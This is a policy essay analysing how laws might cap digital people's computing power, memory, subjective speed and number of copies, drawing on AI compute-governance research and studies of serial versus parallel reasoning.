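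Ord's finding undermines the thresholds for AI because they don't restrict the computation used to run a system. A cap on a digital person would restrict it, so the cap is better designed in this respect. But according to the rule of thumb, a developer who must run an artificial person on a tenth of the computation can compensate with about five times as much training. Emulations can't do this directly, but they could study for longer, or a company could scan only exceptionally able people. A cap on the computation used to run a digital person would not prevent any of these.

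Ord considers counting the computing used to run a model towards the legal threshold, but thinks this would cause serious problems. Present rules are meant to identify dangerous objects, whereas a combined threshold would depend on what someone was doing with the model at the time. That objection is weaker for digital people, since the law already regulates what people do. But the computing used to run a model is much easier to spread over several locations than the computing used to train it, so a limit on each data centre would miss a digital person who ran parts of their work in ten of them.

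### How fast a fixed number loosens

Barnett gives estimates that the computing needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. To keep a threshold equally strict, legislators would have to reduce it by the same factor:

threshold after t years = original threshold / gᵗ

where g is the yearly factor. With g = 3, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. With g = 60, it would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²². In the slow case the threshold halves every seven or eight months, and in the fast case every two months. Few legislatures could keep up with even the slow case by amending statutes, so they would have to let a regulator change the number or write a schedule of reductions into the law.

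In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, so most of them fall below California's threshold. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but a fixed amount of it now produces much more capability than it used to.

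A schedule of reductions would need a forecast of g, and g may not be stable. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones. In an invented example, one technique gives a 1.1-times gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-times gain at 10²⁵. A rate measured at the frontier could therefore overstate how quickly a low threshold loosens, which is a modest argument for setting thresholds low.

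Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two. The change came around April 2024, not long before reasoning models arrived. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. Capability growth differs from g because it also reflects spending on more computing, but a schedule based on the g of 2023 would probably be too slow by now.

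These rates come from AI training, and the rates for emulations would probably differ. An emulation has to keep the processes that make it that particular person, which rules out many shortcuts and might make g smaller. But c could fall suddenly. If neuroscientists showed that an emulation can do without the detailed electrical behaviour of its cells, the requirement might drop from 10²² to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s as soon as engineers had rewritten the software. A limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would then allow speed 1 instead of 0.0001, and no one could plan for that jump in a schedule of yearly reductions.

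The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also ban research on AI algorithms that advances towards superintelligence, because models trained with a fixed amount of computation would otherwise keep improving. Barnett thinks that some such restriction would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months, but warns that it would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. A similar ban for emulations would cover research into running people more efficiently. That research would also make digital people's lives cheaper and bring anyone stuck below speed 1 closer to a normal life, which seems a lot to give up to keep a legal limit accurate.

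### How closely computing power tracks danger

Computing power tracks thinking speed well for one person on one version of their software, apart from losses to communication between chips. If the danger comes from speed or the number of copies, a limit on computing power restricts it. A person also can't get around this limit by trading copies for speed, as they could with a separate limit on either one.

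Computing power is a poor measure of how capable different people are. The estimates of c differ by a factor of ten billion between the first and last rows of the table for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and that difference may have no effect on what the person can do. A limit on computing also doesn't account for knowledge, so it would be the same for a weapons expert and a poet. Computing power is an even worse measure across years, at least if emulation software improves nearly as fast as AI has. A fixed limit therefore works best for stopping very large concentrations, such as one person having a million times the computing of anyone else, and works badly for distinguishing between people who are within a few powers of ten of each other.

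Regulators would need some way to notice that the limit had stopped working. Several signs are possible:

- The cost of running a reference emulation falls. A regulator could choose an animal brain, publish the fewest operations per second anyone needs to run it at normal speed, and use it as a gauge. Zanichelli and colleagues put a mouse at about 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If someone manages it with a tenth of that, the limit for humans has probably loosened about tenfold as well.
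- People under the limit begin to do what previously took more than the limit. The equivalent has already happened in AI, where models below 10²⁶ FLOP have advanced the frontier.
- Fewer people run up against the limit while the amount of work they do keeps growing. Either they have more efficient code or they are doing their thinking somewhere the law doesn't count.
- A person could exceed the limit in a building that nobody would notice. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect sites of about 10,000 H100 chips or more, which is roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and may miss smaller ones. A limit of 10¹⁸ is already below that, so enforcing it would depend on monitoring the chips themselves.

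The obvious response to the first three signs is to lower the limit, which for AI models mostly inconveniences developers but could be much worse for digital people. Suppose that new code lets most emulations run on a tenth of the computation, and the regulator cuts the limit to a tenth to match. Anyone who stays on the old code would then run at a tenth of their former speed. Some would have good reason to stay on it, because they doubt that the version of them running on the new code would be the same person. A regulator could let them keep the old limit, but would then have to verify that they were still using the old code.

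## Limiting memory

A digital person's "memory" can mean three things. The first is fast memory, which holds the current values of all the mind's neurons and synapses while it runs. It sits on or next to the processors, and on AI chips it is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The second is storage, which is slower and cheaper and holds records, backups and dormant copies. The third is what the person remembers, such as a childhood address or a recipe for nerve gas.

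A cap could apply to fast memory or storage, because both are measured in bytes and an inspector can count them from the hardware. But a limit on the hardware's bytes would barely restrict what a person remembers. The 2008 roadmap, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, cites an estimate by Landauer, based on memory experiments, that people learn about 2 bits per waking second. That is roughly a billion bits in a lifetime, or 125 megabytes. The roadmap's model of a brain as spiking neurons takes 8,000 terabytes (TB), so nearly all of that space describes how the brain works rather than what the person has learned.

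### How much a mind needs

The roadmap estimates memory for the same levels of detail as computing power. It also estimates that a mouse has 0.1% as many synapses as a human. The third column here uses that ratio and assumes that memory scales with synapses.

| Level of detail | Human, fast memory | Mouse, fast memory | Human, FLOP/s at speed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 8,000 TB | 8 TB | 10¹⁸ |
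| Detailed electrical behaviour | 10,000 TB | 10 TB | 10²² |
| Cell chemistry | 1,000,000 TB | 1,000 TB | 10²⁵ |

From the first row to the last, the computing requirement grows by a factor of ten million, but the memory requirement grows by a factor of only 125. A more detailed model has more values to store, which increases both requirements. It also updates those values more often and does more arithmetic at each update, which increases only the computing requirement. A legislature that doesn't know how much detail an emulation needs would therefore misjudge a memory cap by much less than a computing cap.

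The mouse figures may be several times too high. The roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ synapses in a human brain, while the forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives 170 trillion. At the roadmap's 8 to 10 bytes per synapse, the lower count gives about 1,400 to 1,700 TB for a human and 1 to 2 TB for a mouse.

Zanichelli and colleagues quote a far wider range from the roadmap, 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits for a human. The upper figure looks like an error, because the roadmap's stated assumptions (10¹¹ neurons, 10⁴ compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment) give 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14,000 TB. With that correction, the range is 625 to 14,000 TB, a factor of 22 instead of two trillion. The corrected range could still be too low, since the brain's chemistry may matter.

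A mistake in a memory cap would do more harm than one in a computing cap, though. Someone over a computing limit can run more slowly, but someone whose mind doesn't fit in the permitted memory can't run at all unless the program keeps fetching parts of the mind from storage, which would be extremely slow. A cap of 10,000 TB would allow one emulation of the type in either of the first two rows of the table, but none of the type in the third.

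### Why fast memory doesn't limit speed

A simulation keeps one current value for each quantity and overwrites it at every update. Running the same mind twice as fast means overwriting the values twice as often, which takes no extra space. A second emulation has its own values and needs its own space. So the memory M and the bandwidth B (bytes moved between memory and processors per second) follow different formulas:

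M = N × m

B = N × s × b

Here N is the number of emulations in memory, m is the memory each one needs, s is their speed, and b is the number of bytes each moves per subjective second. Speed appears only in the second formula. In one of the roadmap's estimates, by Fiala, a brain takes up 2 × 10¹⁶ bits (2,500 TB), updates every 10 milliseconds, and moves 256,000 TB per second. At speed 2 it would move 512,000 TB per second and still occupy 2,500 TB.

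A cap on fast memory also limits the size of a mind, which a cap on computing power doesn't. A mind with ten times the usual number of neurons, running at speed 0.1, uses about as much computing power as an ordinary person at speed 1, but it needs ten times the memory. If the legislature is worried about enlarged minds that think slowly but better than any human, a memory cap would stop such minds.

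But a memory cap alone does not limit the thinking rate. Suppose the permitted memory holds one emulation. Ten copies could take turns in it, each running at speed 10 for six minutes of every hour and waiting in storage for the rest, so each would average speed 1. Swapping them need not take long. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Google has demonstrated 13 petabits per second inside a data centre, fast enough to move 8,000 TB in about five seconds if the storage could keep up.

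A cap on memory bandwidth would close this gap, and bandwidth may already limit speed on present hardware. Holding 8,000 TB takes 100,000 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes (GB) each. Together they do about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, enough in theory to run a spiking-neuron emulation at speed 100. But an H100 can read its whole memory only about 40 times a second, and the roadmap's spiking model needs 1,000 updates a second at speed 1. A program that read everything at every update would therefore run at about speed 0.04. Event-driven code would run much faster, so a fixed bandwidth cap would allow higher speeds as software improved, just as a computing cap does. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak computing power has grown about threefold every two years and memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold, which suggests that bandwidth will remain the bottleneck for some time.

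### Copies that share their memory

The formula M = N × m overstates the memory that copies of present AI systems need. A language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, usually stay fixed while people use it, so one set can serve many conversations at once. Each conversation needs separate memory only for what differs, mainly the record of its own text so far. If the weights take 1 TB and each conversation takes 10 GB, 100 copies with one conversation each need 2 TB when they share the weights and 101 TB when each has its own. If such a system were legally a person, a memory cap would hardly limit the number of its copies.

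Emulations could share much less of their memory. In the roadmap's spiking model, each connection takes 4 bytes to record which neurons it joins and another 4 for its changing state. Copies of one person could share the wiring data for as long as their wiring stayed the same, so each extra copy would need 4,000 TB instead of 8,000. The model behind the 14,000 TB estimate has 10 fixed parameters and 4 changing variables per compartment. If the parameters stayed fixed, an extra copy would need 4/14 of the full amount, which is also 4,000 TB. By these estimates, sharing cuts the memory needed for an extra copy to between 29% and 50% of the full amount, compared with 1% in the AI example.

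Learning would reduce even that saving, because it changes synapses and sometimes the wiring itself. Some simple models treat the fast activity of neurons separately from slow changes in synaptic strength, which would let copies share the slow part for a while. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap, realistic models often mix the two, since voltage, calcium levels and conductance all interact at the synapse. Synapses can change within minutes, and larger rewiring takes days or weeks. Two copies that had lived apart for a year might still have most of their wiring in common, and software could store one as a list of differences from the other. Nobody knows how long that list would be, because neuroscientists still can't reliably track such changes in a living brain.

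So a memory cap limits the number of copies fairly well for emulations, at least until someone finds a better way for copies to share memory, but it works very badly for artificial people who resemble today's AI. A drafter who wants to limit copies of both would have to cap the number of copies directly.

### Accelerator memory in a draft treaty

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues already regulates computers by their memory. Its threshold for registering and monitoring a cluster is 16 H100s, which applies to accelerator memory (1,280 GB) as well as computing power. The 2025 draft counted only computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, explains the change in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Under a computing limit alone, someone could secretly train a large model on thousands of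 small sites connected over the internet, each below the limit. In MIRI's simulation, adding the memory limit means an evader needs five times as many sites and pays nearly twice as much. More sites also require more technicians, who might report the operation.

Memory is a useful second measure because training a model takes much more of it than running one. *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera et al., 2025) assumes 20 bytes per parameter to train a model the size of GPT-4, which it puts at 1.8 trillion parameters, so the training state fills about 461 chips of 80 GB. Running the model at 2 bytes per parameter would take about 45. A site with 1,280 GB could hold the training state of a model with 64 billion parameters. The memory limit can be stricter than the computing limit for older chips. An A100 can have as much memory as an H100 but does only about a third as many operations per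 second, so about 50 A100s fit under the computing limit and only 16 under the memory limit.

Scher and colleagues still consider memory less important than operations per second. For emulations, memory could easily matter more. Even the low estimate for a human emulation, 1,400 TB, is about a thousand times the treaty's memory limit, and a mouse emulation, at 1.4 TB, would just exceed it. A computer that held a human emulation in accelerator memory would have to be registered even if the person ran too slowly to reach the computing limit.

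However, the wording covers only the memory attached to accelerators. Tithi and colleagues describe how operators already move inactive parts of a model into the slower memory of ordinary processors and fetch them back when needed. An emulation could do the same to get around the limit, though it would run more slowly. A cap on digital people would work better if it counted all the memory that holds the running mind, whatever kind of chip that memory is attached to.

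### Ability per parameter

How well a memory cap would track danger depends on whether larger minds are more capable, and research on language models shows that this varies by ability. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures a model's "capability density", or ability per parameter, by dividing the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well by the number the model actually has. A model with 7 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 14 billion has a density of 2. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the densing law was fitted to 29 open models, which showed density doubling about every 3.3 months.

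At that rate, ability per parameter rises about twelvefold a year, and a cap on a model's size would loosen equally fast. The true rate may be much lower. In a commonly cited example, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard tests. That is a tenfold gain in three years, while the law predicts more than a thousandfold. But even a tenfold gain would make a fixed limit on size a poor guide to reasoning ability.

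Factual knowledge has not followed the densing law. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the year someone founded a minor museum. A model can't work out such answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them. Earlier studies estimated that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. On 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which explained 91% of the variation. If factual knowledge had followed the densing law, scores at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, Li measured 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

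For an artificial person built like a language model, a memory cap would limit how many facts they know by heart but leave their reasoning free to improve. That seems the opposite of what a legislature would want for most of the dangers it has in mind, since facts are what a person can most easily get elsewhere. Memory size is even weaker evidence of capability in emulations, because adult human brains have broadly similar numbers of neurons, so emulations of an expert and a beginner would need about the same memory.

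### Notes, databases and forgetting

A digital person with limited internal memory can keep notes, query a database or search the internet. Li cites a study by Mallen and colleagues in which language models succeeded by looking up obscure facts they couldn't recall. Looking things up is an imperfect substitute for memory, because a person has to know enough to search for the right thing, and may miss connections between facts they have never had in mind together. It also works less well for fast minds, because at speed 1,000 a search that takes one second of clock time feels like a wait of almost 17 minutes.

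If the law counted outside sources towards the limit, a digital person would use up their allowance by owning a library, although biological people may own libraries freely.

A storage limit is better suited to preventing someone from keeping thousands of dormant copies ready to start. Each copy takes 8,000 TB, so a limit of 100,000 TB would leave room for 12 complete copies, or more if the software stores only the differences between them. Unless the law exempted scans, though, the limit would also prevent a person from keeping the scan of their own brain. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, the raw images from scanning a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, and even after 128-fold compression they would take about 2,000 times as much space as the running mind.

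Memory limits can also force people to forget. An emulation with a fixed number of synapses stores new memories by changing existing synapses, so it doesn't need more bytes as it learns, and a cap above its present size would never require it to delete anything. But a person might have to delete memories if a regulator lowered the cap below that size, or if they had added a module that records everything they see and it filled up. Counting diaries and archives toward the cap would have a similar effect on anyone who relied on them to remember their past.

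Methods designed for AI chips could limit a digital person's memory by accident. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists frequent "memory wipes" among the checks that could slow illicit training. On a chip used only to answer queries, a wipe does little harm, because the operator can reload the model. If the chip holds a person, a wipe destroys all their memories since their last backup, and it kills them if they have no backup.

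A drafter could avoid most forced forgetting by applying the cap only to memory that people add after the law takes effect. Anyone who had already expanded their memory would then keep the advantage permanently, and others would have a strong reason to expand theirs before the deadline.

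## Limiting subjective speed

An emulation advances in steps. In each step, the program calculates the state of every neuron a fraction of a millisecond later and stores the result. Subjective speed is the number of steps multiplied by the simulated time each one covers, divided by the clock time that has passed. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 10,000 steps per clock second is a speed of 1, and 10 million is a speed of 1,000.

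The definition assumes that a simulated second feels like a second. That is plausible for a faithful copy of a brain, but less so for an edited one. If an editor made every neuron respond twice as quickly in simulated time, the person might think twice as much per simulated second while the official speed stayed at 1.

An artificial mind with no biological original has no simulated time. A language model writes tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another. An inspector could count tokens per second, but nobody knows how many tokens make a subjective second, or whether the question has an answer. Comparing the mind with humans doesn't give a single speed either, because the result depends on the task. If a report and a plan each take a human an hour, an artificial person might finish the report in ten seconds but need two hours for the plan. They would be 360 times as fast as the human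 at the report and half as fast at the plan. A law could set a conversion rate, such as ten tokens to the subjective second, but developers could then train minds to get more done with each token. Speed limits therefore suit emulations much better than other digital people.

### What speed buys and what it costs

At speed 1,000, a digital person who learns at midnight of an 8 a.m. deadline has 8,000 subjective hours to prepare, or about four years of full-time work. Their reaction time falls from perhaps 0.2 seconds to 0.2 milliseconds. Even at speed 50, a four-year degree takes 29 days.

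Fast reactions are probably the weakest reason for a cap, because ordinary programs already react in microseconds. A digital person at speed 1 can write an attack in advance and let it run at machine speed, as biological humans do now. A speed cap only hinders attacks that need new thinking while they are under way, such as when the defenders keep changing their response.

Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em* that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. If so, a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed in that range. A company that needs 1,000 hours of thought from one digital person would pay no more to get it in one hour than in six weeks. It might pay less for the faster option, because a fast mind occupies its memory for less time per subjective hour. Grace (2015)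 explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that slowing down stops saving money once memory is the main cost. Grace reports Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest speed worth running as one ten-billionth of human speed, at which the history of the universe would feel like about a year.

Hanson expects working emulations to typically run at 1,000 times human speed, with managers and programmers among the fast ones. A fast manager can supervise more people. At 16 times human speed, they could give each of sixteen teams an hour of thought in every clock hour. Hanson also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible if leaders could run faster than everyone else, which is a reason to worry about seizures of power. But if 1,000 times human speed is normal, a cap at 10 times would slow down most of the workforce to restrain a few dangerous people. Hanson also doesn't expect faster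 thinking alone to raise economic growth much, which weakens the argument that a cap is needed to prevent economic dominance.

One objection to the claim about cost is that chips use disproportionately more energy at higher clock rates, because higher rates need higher voltages. Hanson's estimate avoids this by assuming very parallel hardware, so that an operator gains speed by spreading the mind over more processors, but this works only up to a point. A chip running at two billion cycles a second has 200,000 cycles for each 0.1-millisecond step at speed 1, and 200 at speed 1,000. At speed 1,000,000 it has a fifth of a cycle, so Hanson's upper figure would need either much faster chips or a coarser simulation.

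Extra processors can share the work within a step, but they can't start the next step until the present one is finished. They also have to exchange results, and at speed 1,000, light travels 30 metres in the time available for one step, which is shorter than many data centre halls. Signals between distant parts of a brain take several milliseconds, so a program could put those parts on distant chips without falling behind. But the hardware has to be well connected, and present connections fall far short, as shown by the human-scale model that ran at 1/120 of real time.

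Distance also limits whom a fast person can talk to. Hanson calculates that two people running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. At that speed, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds shrinks to 0.1 milliseconds, just long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back.

Running an emulation faster can take a prohibitive amount of hardware and power, even if both grow only in proportion to speed. If an emulation needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at speed 1, the arithmetic alone takes about 10,000 H100 chips, which draw about 7 megawatts. At speed 1,000 it takes ten million chips and 7 gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. Very few people could exceed a speed limit that required this much hardware, and a power company would notice those who did. If a mind needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, speed 1,000 takes a thousand chips,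 so a legal limit would matter much sooner.

### Projects that have to wait

Thinking faster doesn't make the rest of the world faster. Amdahl's law applies to a fast person who sometimes has to wait, just as it does to extra processors:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Here s is the person's speed and w is the share of the project spent waiting on the outside world at speed 1. Suppose a project takes 100 days at speed 1, including 10 days of waiting. At speed 1,000, the person does the 90 days of thinking in about two hours but still waits 10 days, so they finish the project 9.9 times as fast. If half the project is waiting, they finish only about twice as fast.

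| Share of waiting | Speed 10 | Speed 100 | Speed 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 times sooner | 91 times | 500 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |

A cap at speed 10 would barely slow someone in the bottom row, while someone in the top row would take fifty times as long as at speed 1,000. So the cap mostly restricts work that is nearly all thinking.

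Nobody seems to have measured w for harmful projects, so sorting them involves some guesswork. Attacks on software probably involve very little waiting, since attackers can practise on their own copy of the target, though they still have to wait for computers to run the code. Theoretical work, such as designing a weapon on paper, involves almost none until someone needs to test the design. Construction involves a lot, and so does laboratory work, because cells grow at their own pace and suppliers take days to deliver.

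Speed hardly shortens a digital person's attempt to persuade a biological human, because most of the conversation consists of waiting for the human to read and reply. But a fast digital person can use that time for other conversations. At speed 1,000, they could argue with hundreds of people at once and give each of them careful attention.

The formula may overstate how much laboratory work limits a fast thinker, because it treats the waiting time as fixed. A person with subjective years to plan each experiment might need fewer experiments. If careful planning halves the number of experiments in a project that is 50% waiting, the person finishes about four times as fast instead of twice as fast, which is still far short of a thousand times.

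### One long line of thought or many short ones

A speed cap would be hard to get around on problems where many slow thinkers can't replace one fast thinker. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) compares easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. Several people can fill in the blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on the others, so extra people don't help. Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical reasoning, planning a series of decisions, and simulating physical systems have the same serial structure. Their argument is about the hardest cases, and they accept that many practical cases may have parallel or approximate solutions.

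Researchers directly test the trade-off between one long line of reasoning and many short attempts by giving a language model a fixed number of tokens to use on either. When it makes many attempts, the model picks an answer from them by voting or checking.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, built a task that favours long reasoning. A model sees a shuffled list of links between numbered points and has to work out which of two points connects to a starting point. In the simplest version, the links form two separate chains, and the model can look up one point's neighbours at a time. The researchers prove that an attempt with fewer look-ups than about half the number of links in a chain is no better than a coin toss, so voting over any number of such attempts doesn't help. On a more complicated network with dead ends, a small model they trained did better with one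 long attempt than with many short ones at every total amount of reasoning. They limit the claim to this kind of task. They also found that longer attempts had diminishing returns, and that once each attempt was long enough, adding attempts helped more than lengthening them.

The difference is smaller in competitive programming. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 456 hard problems. In the serial condition, the model wrote a program, checked it, and revised it based on the check, for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel condition, it wrote up to 16 programs independently and picked the one it judged most likely to be correct. At about 160,000 tokens per problem, the serial method solved 49% of the problems and the parallel method solved 45%.

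Other comparisons disagree about which method is better:

- *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that serial refinement beat parallel voting by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points on difficult science questions, with budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.
- *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested long tasks in which a model has to carry out many steps without a mistake. Voting over parallel answers helped only slightly and came nowhere near the gain from reasoning step by step.
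- *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) has the opposite result. With 16,000 tokens, parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate than making the model continue a single line of thought, which sometimes made its answers worse.
- *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares eight quick attempts with one reasoned attempt on three programming benchmarks. The quick attempts won by 1.3 points on one benchmark, lost by 1.3 on another and practically tied on the third.

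*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Gu and colleagues asked models for up to eight solutions to each mathematics or programming problem, either independently or one after another. Independent solutions did better, apparently because a model that can see its previous answer explores less. In one chain, the fifth, seventh and eighth solutions contained the same program. But the comparison matched the number of solutions, not the number of tokens, and the models thought much less before each later solution. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the two methods compare when given equal computing, though it does show that a mind can waste extra time by repeating its earlier work.

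Parallel work can also shorten a line of thought, though some of the thinking must still happen in sequence. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025), a model alternated between parallel attempts and a short summary that fed into the next round. It scored 90.6% on a mathematics benchmark, while purely serial refinement scored 90.4% with the same total of 442,000 tokens. The longest chain in the parallel method was only 172,000 tokens. If this carries over to digital people, a group of cooperating copies at speed 1 could finish such a problem as soon as one person at speed 2.57.

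So a speed cap is probably easy to get around for puzzles whose answers are easy to check, and hard for long tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Humans may explore alternatives better or worse than these models do. Another difference is that a typical language model needs more computation for each further token as its text gets longer, while an emulation needs the same amount per subjective second however long it has been thinking.

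### Does more time raise the ceiling?

Speed might let a person do things they could never do at speed 1, or it might only let them do the same things sooner. Louis Thurstone's definition of ability in psychology implies the latter. He defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of success given infinite time. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), who cite this idea in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, expect performance to level off as people slow down. On this view, a faster person has the same ability but reaches their ceiling sooner.

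*Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) tested how time limits affect accuracy by randomly dividing 295 students into three groups and giving them 18 pattern-completion puzzles. Students with no limit took 12 minutes on average, and the slowest took 30. A limit of 20 minutes, enough for almost everyone, lowered accuracy by 0.35 standard deviations, and a limit of 10 minutes lowered it by 0.59. Running out of time can't explain the drop in the 20-minute group, which left only four puzzles unanswered in total. Those students hurried from the first puzzle and used worse strategies.

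These results suggest that a digital person who thinks fast enough to feel no time pressure would do somewhat better than one who feels rushed. They don't suggest that an extra thousand hours would help, since students who could have stayed longer chose to leave. But the students took part for course credit, so some may have left out of boredom before reaching their limit. Speed is also a poor guide to quality when comparing people. According to *The myth that slow test-takers are worse students*, slow students do as well on average as fast ones if teachers let them finish.

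An AI system can stop improving with more time on one line of thought, yet still improve by running several at once. Zhang and colleagues' serial method levelled off at about 55% after 500,000 tokens. Running 16 such lines at once and choosing the best answer raised the score to 61%, but used 7.6 million tokens. When they drew 256 independent answers from a related version of the model, at least one was right for about 73% of the problems, so the model could often produce a correct program that it failed to recognise, and more time on one line of thought didn't fix that. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' task, by contrast, enough time allowed a system to solve problems it could otherwise only guess at.

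In practical projects, a speed cap would prevent some achievements if there was a deadline, but only delay them if there wasn't. *RoboTeam* (2026) compares a single AI agent with three kinds of agent team at controlling groups of robot arms. Given six hours per task, the teams completed 22 or 23 tasks and the single agent completed 14. With up to 24 hours, all four systems completed between 27 and 29. The teams were faster because they shared the work, not because each agent thought faster, but a speed cap would similarly reduce how much could be done in a fixed time.

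Delay matters less to a person who doesn't age. A project that needs 200 years of one person's thought is impossible for a biological human, but an emulation could finish it in 200 years at speed 1, or in ten weeks at speed 1,000. However, Hanson predicts that emulations would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones within a few subjective centuries. If so, someone at speed 1,000 would reach the end of their career in a few months. They could restart from an earlier saved state, but would lose what they had learned since.

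### Peak speed, average speed and hours per year

A law could limit a person's speed at every moment, their average speed over some period, or the number of subjective hours they live in a year. A yearly average and a yearly number of hours are the same limit in different units, because speed 2 for a year is 17,520 subjective hours. As with computing power, longer periods allow bigger bursts. The three limits below all allow the same total over a year:

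| Limit | Most thought in one hour | Most thought in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of 2 | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| Average speed of 2 over any 24 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| 17,520 subjective hours in any year | 17,520 hours | 17,520 hours |

A peak limit is the only one of the three that reliably keeps people from outpacing police, courts and the operators of a power grid. Its main fault is that it also restricts defenders. If criminals break the limit, or use ordinary software that it doesn't cover, a security team still has to respond at speed 2. The law could exempt emergency teams, but that would create a small group who can outthink everyone else, which a cap is partly meant to prevent. A peak limit also does little about slow accumulation, because someone who runs at speed 2 without a break gains an extra year of thought every year.

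A cap on average speed lets a digital person think faster in an emergency, but it allows attackers the same bursts. Leaving paused time out of the average would stop people from saving up thought by switching themselves off, but they could still do it by running very slowly. For example, a person could run at speed 0.001 for 23 hours, using almost no computing, and then at speed 48 for one hour, for an average of about 2. Shortening the averaging period works better, and in practice every peak limit is an average over the shortest interval that an inspector can measure.

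A limit on subjective hours makes most sense against dangers that build up slowly, such as one person acquiring centuries of expertise. But it also limits how much life a person gets. An annual limit below 8,760 hours, the length of a calendar year, forces people to spend part of the year switched off or slowed down, and time spent asleep or with friends uses up the allowance as quickly as work does. A legislature could exempt rest, but inspectors would then have to examine people's thoughts to know whether someone who appears to be resting is planning something.

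## Limiting the number of copies

The difficulty in limiting copies is deciding what to count, although the limit is a whole number and so looks easier to write than any other cap. A law could count running instances, meaning every mind running at a given moment. It could count origins, treating everyone who descends from the same scan as one lineage. Or it could count legal persons, as defined by a statute or a court.

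These rules give different results as soon as anyone makes a copy. In the table, Albert is an emulation, and the last column assumes that a copy becomes a separate person once its experiences differ from the original's.

| Case | Running instances | Origins | Legal persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert and a paused copy who has lived separately | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Albert and a backup that has never run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
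| Albert and a copy who exists for one hour | 2, then 1 | 1 | 2, then 1 |
| Albert and a copy who left ten years ago | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Albert merged with Bob | 1 or more | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Albert's program running twice on identical inputs | 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

Albert can make a million copies of himself without raising the count of origins, so a law that counts origins must also limit how many running instances each origin may have. In practice, the law would give each origin or legal person an allowance and count running instances against it.

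### Paused, brief and distant copies

A count of running instances leaves out paused copies and backups. That seems right for judging danger at a given moment, since a paused person does nothing, but a lineage with one running member and 10,000 paused ones could exceed the limit within seconds. Counting paused people has a worse side effect, because a lineage at its limit would then have to delete someone before making a new copy.

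A limit on how many copies run at once also allows very high turnover. Under a limit of ten, someone who replaces every copy each hour creates 87,600 people a year without exceeding it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect economic pressure towards such turnover, because an owner can immediately replace a deleted mind with a mature mind of the newest edition, while a human pregnancy takes nine months and produces a baby. A legislature that objects to so many short lives would also need to limit how many copies anyone may create in a year.

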